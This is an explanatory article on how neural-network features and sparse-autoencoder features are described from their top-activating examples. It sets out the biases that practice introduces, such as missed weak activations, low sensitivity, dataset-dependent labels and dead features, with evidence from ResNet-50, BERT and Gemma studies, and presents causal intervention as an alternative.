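# Bias in explanations of neural features from top-activating examples, and causal intervention as an alternative

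## What is a neural feature, and how is it explained from the inputs that activate it most?

A feature is a unit inside a neural network that researchers treat as one thing to explain. It may be a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. Researchers usually explain a feature by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, called its top-activating examples, and describing what they have in common. If the top-activating examples of a feature in a vision model are all photographs of dogs, its description will be something like "dogs".

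Explaining a feature from the inputs that activate it most is a practice in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. This means generalizing from a few extreme cases to everything the feature does. An alternative is to change the feature's activation and describe how the network's output changes.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

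A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A neuron is one entry in the resulting list, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given input. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron is either off or on to some degree. Most modern networks also divide their input into positions. A vision model cuts a picture into square patches, and a language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each neuron has a separate activation at each position.

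The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a point in a *d*-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. To measure how strongly a direction is present, one multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight and adds the results. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image classifiers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic units of a network correspond to directions. They called this claim speculative. They often found single neurons the most helpful directions to study, and other combinations more useful only in some cases. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the claim has since held up for many concepts and failed for others, so it works best as an approximation.

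Researchers look beyond individual neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers optimised images to excite the neuron, the results contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some hidden resemblance among the three. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and any short label for it has to leave something out.

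The leading account of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A high-dimensional space can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, so activity along one barely affects the activity measured along another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this in very small networks with synthetic data, such as one with five features and two dimensions. The networks stored the extra features when those features were sparse, meaning that each was absent from most inputs. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features.

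A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to separate the overlapping features. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of feature activations, one for each feature *i*:

fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

Here **e**ᵢ is a vector of learned weights and bᵢ a learned number that sets how much evidence it takes for the feature to switch on. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a sum:

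**x̂** = **c** + f₁(**x**) **d**₁ + f₂(**x**) **d**₂ + … + fₙ(**x**) **d**ₙ

The vector **d**ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, that is, what the feature contributes to the network's activations when it is active; **c** is a constant. Training pushes down the sum of two quantities:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, whose weight λ the researchers choose, penalizes active features so that the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from only a few. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder directions long.

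*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this version to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image-processing part of two models that handle both images and text. Instead of using a penalty term, the encoder in these SAEs keeps a fixed number of its largest values and sets the rest to zero.

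This training does not name the features. Feature 31,164,353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, for example, had only a number and a vector until someone worked out that it relates to the Golden Gate Bridge.

### From top examples to a description

The standard procedure for finding a name runs as follows.

1. Run a dataset of images or texts through the network and record the feature's activation at every position of every input.
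2. Reduce the activations within each input to a single score, usually their mean or their maximum over positions.
3. Sort the inputs by score.
4. Keep the top *k*, where *k* is often between five and twenty.
5. Show these to an explainer, which may be a person or a language model, and ask what they share.

For images, Ferrando and colleagues average a feature's activation over positions and keep five images. For text, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established the practice of using the maximum activation instead, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) give the details in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The method takes 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the training data of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token then go to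 GPT-4, which writes the explanation.

Ranking examples by mean rather than maximum activation can change which ones rank highest. Suppose a vision model divides each photograph into 256 patches. In one photograph, the feature has an activation of 8 on a single patch and zero on the rest, so its maximum is 8 and its mean is about 0.03. In another, it has an activation of 1 on 64 patches and zero on the rest, so its maximum is 1 and its mean is 0.25. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean, and an explainer may describe the two quite differently.

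Researchers also have to decide how to show the explainer where in each example the feature is active. With images, they can cover every patch where it is inactive or overlay a heatmap on the whole image. With text, Bills and colleagues listed every token next to its activation. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. This layout also produced better descriptions when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but with GPT-4 the layouts did about equally well.

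The last step assumes that the examples have only one pattern in common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of such pipelines, includes a prompt instructing the explainer to "focus on the common pattern across all examples". But the examples may share several patterns, only one of which excites the feature. If the explainer names something that often appears alongside that pattern instead of the pattern itself, the error is called contextual bias.

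Some pipelines also include examples that activate the feature less strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show the explainer 40 short excerpts from different parts of the feature's activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. But much current work still relies mainly on the strongest examples, and work in vision often uses only those.

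### How the procedure became standard

Visual neuroscientists have long shown a cell many stimuli and noted which ones excite it, as Olah and colleagues point out. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) applied an early version of this technique to deep networks in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They computed a unit's activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions, removed overlapping duplicates and displayed the highest-scoring ones. Some units responded to people or printed text, others to arrays of dots or highlights on shiny surfaces. A person interpreted the units by looking at these cropped regions, which contain less irrelevant scenery than whole photographs.

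Researchers also inspected single neurons in language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, according to Barez and colleagues. Larger networks had too many neurons to inspect this way, so Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Other groups soon applied the method to SAE features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) proposes a way to describe features without any examples, but still lists inference from strongly activating examples as one of the two main approaches to SAE features. The other approach starts from a chosen concept and searches for features that match it.

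Part of the appeal of top examples is that they require no theory of what the network represents, whereas a search for a chosen concept can find only what the researcher thought of beforehand. They are also efficient to collect, since one pass over the dataset yields the activations of every feature. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features with their pipeline at 200 dollars. The pattern in the examples is also often obvious. For instance, the texts that most strongly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature repeatedly mention the bridge by name. However, Templeton and colleagues chose that feature and the others presented with it for their straightforward interpretations, so they are weak evidence of how clear the pattern typically is.

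### Low-level and high-level features

Features respond to properties that vary in abstractness, which affects how well examples can reveal those properties. A low-level feature responds to a simple perceptual property such as an edge, a colour, a texture or blur. Olah and colleagues give two examples from the early layers of InceptionV1. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of a small area contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, such as at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. High-low frequency detectors puzzled the researchers at first because nobody had expected them.

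A high-level feature responds to an object or an abstract concept. Examples include a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' heads whichever way they face, and the unit for people that Girshick and colleagues displayed. For text, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives words that start with "anti-" as a low-level example and legal terminology as a high-level one.

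Low-level features also occur beyond the early layers. In the middle layers of a vision model, Ferrando and colleagues found features for surface texture and repeating patterns alongside features for vehicles and clothing. A photograph of a texture nearly always shows an object too, so an explainer that looks for what five photographs share may well describe the object instead of the texture.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

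Top-activating examples give evidence about what makes a feature activate, and a description of this is called an input-based explanation. An output-based explanation instead describes what the feature changes in the rest of the network and ultimately in the output.

The inputs that activate a feature may not show what effect it has on the model's output. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's short account of work by Bills and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the texts that activate it would look the same either way. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. They could not describe its inputs simply, because it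 activates where such a word is likely to come next, and those places have no obvious wording in common.

To learn how a feature affects a network's output, researchers intervene on it. They can steer the network by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the network runs, or ablate the feature by setting its activation to zero, and see what changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why observation cannot replace this step. Suppose certain activations predict that a language model will refuse a request. The activations may cause the refusal, or something earlier in the network may cause both. Researchers can find out which by replacing the activations and counting refusals, but not by making more observations of the same kind. The result holds only for the conditions tested, and does not establish that these activations are the only mechanism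 of refusal.

The same gap appears in tests of descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two claims that someone might make by labeling a neuron "years": that it activates on all and only the texts that refer to years, and that the network's handling of years depends on it. The first claim could be true of a neuron even if the second is false.

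Researchers can also intervene on the input. Olah and colleagues adjust an image until a neuron responds strongly, so everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, whereas a photograph from a dataset may include details that did not. Another method is steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations of a model that handles both images and text, then have the model describe a blank image. Joshi and colleagues classify descriptions based on activating examples as observational evidence, which may predict when a feature activates without establishing what it does. It is not yet settled whether choosing the strongest examples biases the description, or whether intervention recovers what those examples miss.

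## How much of a feature's behaviour do its strongest activations show?

A feature's strongest activations would be good enough evidence of its behaviour if they accounted for most of what it does, or if its weaker activations followed the same pattern. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the strongest activations in an image classifier account for very little of what its neurons do. They also found neurons whose weaker activations follow a different pattern.

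### The effect of the strongest inputs

The classifier was ResNet-50, and the inputs were the 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of pictures in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so each neuron operates at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. Oikarinen and Weng ablated the channels one at a time and recorded how the network's predictions changed on each photograph.

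They define the impact of neuron *k* on a photograph *x* with correct class *y* as

Iₖ(x, y) = ½ [ΔAccₖ(x, y) − ΔLₖ(x, y)]

ΔAcc is positive if the network classifies the photograph correctly only when the neuron is present, negative if it does so only when the neuron is absent, and zero otherwise. ΔL is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it. The loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Both terms are fractions of the network's total over the whole dataset, which puts them on a common scale. A positive impact means the neuron improved the prediction.

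Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact that falls on the inputs with the highest activations:

TIₖ(β) = (sum of |Iₖ| over the top fraction β of inputs) ÷ (sum of |Iₖ| over all inputs)

Photographs are in order of their mean activation over positions. If every photograph mattered equally, the top 2 per cent would carry 2 per cent of the impact. These are the averages for the first layer, for the last group of layers, and for the whole network:

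| Photographs included | First convolution | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The first two rows match the number of images that two automatic explainers use per neuron, 15 for MILAN and 100 for CLIP-Dissect. The top 15 images are 0.03 per cent of the dataset but carry 0.258 per cent of the impact, so on average each has about 8.6 times the impact of a typical photograph. Strong activations therefore have more impact than weak ones, but there are far too few of them to account for much of the total.

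The ratio also depends heavily on the layer. It is about 10.6 in the last group but only about 1.8 in the first convolution. Neurons in the first convolution detect low-level features such as edges, which nearly every photograph contains. This is probably why they affect most photographs to a similar degree. The overall average obscures this difference between layers because more than half of ResNet-50's channels are in the last group.

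Top Impact has some weaknesses. It adds up absolute values, so a slight harm to a prediction counts as much as a slight help. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any small, steady contribution it makes when nothing it detects is in the picture, which may account for some of the impact on ordinary photographs. And a description can be right even when Top Impact is low, provided the other photographs show the same thing as the top 15. If a neuron responded to dogs at every strength, for example, 15 photographs would be enough to describe it, however small their share of its impact.

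### What the weaker activations contain

Some neurons respond to different things at high and low activations. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136, in the last group of layers, into eight equal intervals and plotted which classes of photograph fell into each. Snow and skiing dominate at high activations, and dog-like animals at lower ones. The explanation methods that use only top images identify the snow but miss the dogs. Neuron 140 responds to birds across most of its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths. A description based on its top images would be too narrow, though not misleading in the same way. Both neurons are illustrations, and the experiment does not show how many neurons have a separate role at low activations.

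Something similar happens in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) plots how strongly single neurons in a Llama model activate on news articles from each topic. For the neurons most relevant to a topic, each topic occupies its own part of the activation range with limited overlap, while for the least relevant neurons the topics overlap heavily. For neuron 1525, science and technology articles near the middle of that topic's range use core technical vocabulary, while those near the upper end are less purely technical and mix in business, with phrases such as "subscription plans".

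The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a harder case because its top examples are so clear. Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the name fits the texts that activate the feature, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median text that activates the feature was rated irrelevant. Its author compares naming the feature after the bridge to naming water "the drowning liquid", but accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations.

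### Describing the whole range as a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron by several concepts, each with a weight. The description doubles as a formula for predicting the activation on any image:

s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

Here P(c | x) is the probability that concept *c* is present in image *x*. The description of neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, so an image that certainly contains skis and none of the other concepts has a predicted activation of about 2.60. The sum can also include concepts that produce weaker activations, with smaller weights, whereas a single phrase has to leave them out.

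The method first gets P(c | x) for every concept and image, either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. It then fits the weights to the neuron's activations on 70 per cent of the images, including the weak activations, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. Finally, it builds a short description by adding one concept at a time, up to a limit of ten. It adds a concept only if doing so raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations on separate images by more than 0.02. In the last group of layers of ResNet-50, descriptions average between four and five concepts.

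On 10,000 images not used in the fitting, predictions from the SigLIP version had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.29 for the version that uses dataset labels, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. This advantage may come partly from longer descriptions and partly from fitting activations directly. Length is unlikely to be the whole reason, because in ViT-B/16, a different type of vision model, the weighted descriptions averaged fewer than two concepts and still had about twice the correlation of CLIP-Dissect's. The test also somewhat favoured the SigLIP version by using a related SigLIP model to turn descriptions into predictions. When Oikarinen and Weng switched to a model from another family, the SigLIP version's correlation on ResNet-50 fell to 0.30, still the highest.

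A stricter test replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted one and measures how closely the network's losses match the originals. A perfect prediction would score 1, and predicting the neuron's average every time would score 0. The SigLIP version scored 0.07, and none of the earlier methods scored above about 0.02. So a description of the full range predicts much more than one from the top images, but it still misses most of what the neuron contributes. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

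The remedy also works less well for low-level features. In the earliest group of layers after the first convolution, the SigLIP version's correlation was 0.23. One reason is that the method works with concepts in whole images and ignores where in the image the neuron is active, which matters more in lower layers. The method is also limited to a fixed list of concepts: the dataset's class names, the labels of an older annotated dataset and 6,800 English nouns.

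### Top, random and decile sampling

A simpler remedy is to keep descriptions in ordinary words and change which examples the explainer sees. For more than 500 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on only the top-activating examples, a random sample of all activating texts, and equal numbers of texts from each tenth of the activation range.

They tested every description on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that did not. A language model had to use the description to tell which texts activate the feature (detection) or whether the highlighted words in a text are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). A third test, embedding, measured how similar each text was to the description. Guessing gives about 0.5 on all three. The median scores were:

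| Source of examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| All deciles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Descriptions from broader sampling scored higher on fuzzing and detection, and descriptions from top examples scored higher on embedding. All these gaps are small compared with the differences between features. For descriptions from top examples, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.62 to 0.82.

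The two kinds of description differ more clearly in the errors they lead to than in their medians. With descriptions from top examples, the scoring model was better at recognizing texts that did not activate the feature, but it missed more of the texts that did, especially as activation weakened. With the broader descriptions, accuracy also fell at weak activations, but less steeply. Tests that use only strongly activating texts would not reveal this weakness.

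Paulo and colleagues give an example of each type of failure. In one, the explainer saw a feature's top examples and concluded that the feature was about buffers, meaning physical, chemical or digital things that separate or protect. Given a broader sample, it added zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The additions suggest that the feature responds to the letters "buff" at least as much as to the idea of a buffer, which would be hard to guess from the top examples alone.

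For the other feature, the top examples were about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89 on detection. When the explainer was given the broader sample, it missed this pattern and described words that come before or after prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, little better than guessing. More representative evidence can still lead to a description that is too vague to use.

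So there is a trade-off between specific and complete descriptions, and the best choice of examples depends on the feature. Mixing the top examples with a few weaker ones, as some pipelines do, might avoid both failures, but Paulo and colleagues did not include this mix in the three options they compared here.

### Are weak activations noise?

Some researchers think that weak activations are not worth describing. One reason, for SAE features, is that a weak activation generally means that the network's activation vector is not very similar to the feature's encoder weights. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) therefore recommends setting a minimum activation when evaluating features. A weak activation also has a smaller direct effect on the reconstruction than a strong one.

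In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied concept vectors, which are mostly directions that researchers derive from examples labelled with a known concept, such as "person" or "joy". They found that many tokens belonging to a concept had activations no higher than those of unrelated tokens. In one set of photographs, even at the best layer, only about 40 per cent of the patches showing a concept had higher activations than 98 per cent of the patches from images without it. A picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror produced fairly high activations for "person".

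They then tried to detect whether a concept was present in an image or text by checking whether any single token's activation for that concept exceeded a threshold. For most concepts in a Llama model, detection was most accurate when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's own activations passed. Lower thresholds caused too many false alarms. On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, this method scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best alternative, asking the model directly whether the concept was present, scored 0.69.

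These results show that a strong activation is better evidence than a weak one that a known concept is present. When researchers explain a feature, however, they don't yet know the concept, and the weak activations may be responses to a different one. Someone who had already decided that neuron 136 detects snow would dismiss its activations on dogs as false alarms. The ablations are also evidence against treating all weak activations as noise, at least in ResNet-50, where the half of the photographs with the lowest activations still accounts for 22.5 per cent of the average neuron's impact. SAE features were the one exception Goldberg and colleagues found to the advantage of strong activations. Detection with these features was about equally good however many of the weaker activations passed the threshold, probably because SAE training already suppresses weak activations.

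A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a middle position, weighting each activation by its size. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one text about the bridge and 0.5 on nine texts about other things. The bridge text is only one of ten, but it accounts for 69 per cent of the total activation (10 out of 14.5). The commenter adds that removing small activations also worsens a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. This weighting makes "Golden Gate Bridge" a more reasonable name than the median text suggests, but the name still leaves part of the feature's behaviour undescribed.

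### When the concept is present but the feature is inactive

Including weaker activating examples still doesn't show where a feature stays inactive, since the feature is active in all of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present given that the feature is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active given that the concept is present. A feature can have high specificity and low sensitivity, in which case its name is usually accurate when the feature is active but also covers many cases where it is inactive.

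The Anthropic team measured sensitivity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to each of four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had used as names for features. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, came up too rarely to test. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the passages that contained their concept, even on highly relevant ones. For instance, the brain science feature did not activate on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, and the tourist attraction feature did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat.

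Other features were often active on the passages that the named ones missed. One of these was active on every passage rated at least 9 out of 10 for relevance to tourist attractions, and seems to respond to accounts of their history. The team concluded that several features may together represent a broad topic, each covering part of it. They describe this work as preliminary.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without describing them in words, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, ten of them top examples, and asked it to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. Because the test uses no description, a bad description cannot cause a low score.

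Most features did well, but of 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with very good scores for their descriptions, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether flaws in the new texts explained these failures, human judges assessed texts without knowing where each came from. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real examples themselves. The true rate of low sensitivity could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that were rare or needed a longer context. This excluded 79 per cent of features in the largest SAEs, which have about a million each.

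The two studies used different models and SAEs, but their results probably also differ because of what they tested. Tian and colleagues used texts written to resemble a feature's own examples, while Anthropic used passages that only had to match the feature's name. A feature may be active on nearly everything that resembles its top examples and still be inactive on most of what the name "brain science" covers, because the name is broader than those examples.

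Sensitivity is somewhat lower in larger SAEs. It averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra if algebra has its own feature. Its top examples would all be about mathematics, and a reader could not tell from them that algebra is missing.

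## Can one feature seem to mean different things in different datasets?

Researchers find a feature's top-activating examples by searching a dataset, and searching a different dataset can lead them to describe the same feature differently. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older Google language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers for other programs to use.

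Their main example is neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activate it most ask what a song means, such as one by Eric Clapton. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences begin with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they describe people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone explaining the neuron from only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

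### The BERT experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from the question-answering dataset, 203,736 from Wikipedia more broadly and 198,085 from novels. BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which they treated as the activations of 768 neurons. They picked neurons at random and, for each one, collected the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. They did the same for random directions, and drew sets of ten sentences at random for comparison.

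Two annotators looked at each set and recorded any pattern that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or chosen at random.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for neurons (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for random directions (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
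| Random sentences (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top examples were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random sets that had a pattern. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The experiment was small, and each dataset contributed only five to eight of the 25 neuron results.

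### Random directions with clear patterns

The top examples for random directions in BERT had a pattern about as often as those for neurons, even though nothing in BERT's training singles out a random direction. So a clear pattern in a direction's top examples is not good evidence that the model uses that direction as a unit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the same thing for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left, much as the top images for single neurons did. They found a similar result with photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier. However, they judged the similarity by eye from a few examples.

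A more systematic test in *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), got the opposite result. They studied a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions with the top 0.5 per cent of its activations and compared these with regions that people had labelled with a concept. A neuron counted as a detector for that concept if their overlap was more than 4 per cent of the area they covered together. They then applied a random rotation, which replaces every neuron with a mixture of all 256 but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent.

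Both results can be right because the tests differ. A direction's top few images may look alike even if it misses most other examples of what they share. Bau and colleagues' measure lowers a neuron's score for those misses, and this layer's neurons did far better on it than random directions.

### Why the pattern changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets. Sentences from the four sources fill largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell with high accuracy which source a sentence comes from. The furthest sentences in any given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of comparisons between pairs of datasets. In the rest, the top ten sentences from the two datasets combined would all have come from one of them, hiding the pattern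 in the other.

This explains why the patterns differ. They seem to arise in the first place because sentences close together in the space tend to have similar meanings. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common whatever the direction.

An invented example with two neurons shows how the two causes combine. Suppose there are two datasets, each with two clusters of sentences. The first coordinate is the first neuron's activation. The random direction weights the first coordinate by 0.6 and the second by 0.8.

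| Cluster | Dataset | Position | First neuron | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Questions | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Physics | Questions | (1, 3) | 1 | 3.0 |
| Dated events | Encyclopedia | (3, −3) | 3 | −0.6 |
| School districts | Encyclopedia | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.2 |

The neuron's top examples are about songs in one dataset and dated events in the other. The random direction's top examples are about physics and school districts. Each set looks coherent, although neither the neuron nor the random direction represents any of these topics.

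Bolukbasi and colleagues call a topic like this a local concept. Its sentences form a cluster, but there is no direction in which the topic keeps becoming more common. For example, moving right from the physics questions to (3, 3) does not lead to songs. A global concept has such a direction. If past-tense verbs became more common towards the right everywhere in the space, the first neuron would be a fair measure of the past tense. If this happened only among the encyclopedia sentences, the past tense would be a dataset-level concept, and the description would hold only for that dataset. The top examples may not show which kind of concept it is, because sentences that share a global concept often share a topic too.

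To look for global concepts, the researchers divided the sentences into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. The tokens involved most often were words such as "can", "is" and "was", which are much less striking than song titles.

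Annotator error also contributed. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions. Unusual sentences were another possible cause. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the places in the top-ten lists, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1 or 10 per cent of sentences.

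### Changing the images

The choice of dataset matters in vision as well. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Bau and colleagues' method to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier with two sets of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. About half of the neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. The datasets differ greatly in content, with dogs appearing in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

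Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a dataset that resembles the network's training data, which makes the description fit the inputs the network normally handles. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several datasets, which can reveal that a description is too narrow. This matters if the network will receive other kinds of input.

Resampling one dataset is a weaker check. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new samples from a dataset, with repeats allowed, and label the neuron from each. They report the smallest set of labels that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. A long list indicates that the label depends on which images were in the sample. But every sample comes from the same source, so neuron 221 could still get one stable label from Quora questions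 and a different stable label from novels.

### Features that never activate

Some features have no top examples in a dataset because nothing in it activates them. Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates, but they define "never" differently. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) counts a feature as dead if it stays inactive throughout an evaluation set. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) counts it as dead after a fixed number of tokens without an activation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the strictest definition, that no input activates the feature.

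Under the looser definitions, a feature can be dead in one dataset and alive in another. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text from RedPajama through Gemma 2 9B, in excerpts of 256 tokens. In SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15 per cent of the features in each layer never activated. The figure was 5 per cent with excerpts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. With the Pile, a collection closer to the SAEs' training data, it was 1 per cent even at 256 tokens, so changing the text alone reduced the number of apparently dead features per layer from about 20,000 to about 1,300.

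Many other features activated too rarely to provide a good range of examples. On the RedPajama text, 30 per cent of the features in the larger SAEs activated no more than 200 times, compared with around 10 per cent in an SAE with 16,000 features. Paulo and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs learn more features specific to particular data. A rare feature can still be easy to describe. In the radiology model, a feature for a raised half of the diaphragm was active in 159 of 500,000 samples, but its description was among the most accurate. A random selection of 5,000 samples would contain one or two in which it was active.

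Other features are dead on any ordinary dataset. In some networks, all the activation vectors share a large constant component. If a feature's encoder weights point away from that component, the sum inside the ReLU is always negative, so the feature cannot activate. Further training revives some of these features. The same type of SAE had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72 per cent of its features were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

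Even when a feature has plenty of examples, they may not include everything that activates it. *From Input to Output* (2026) inserts tokens from a model's vocabulary into short templates and measures the activations directly. For one feature, the programming keyword "endforeach" was among the two tokens with the strongest activations in all six templates, but it was absent from the examples on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

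### SAE features on unfamiliar data

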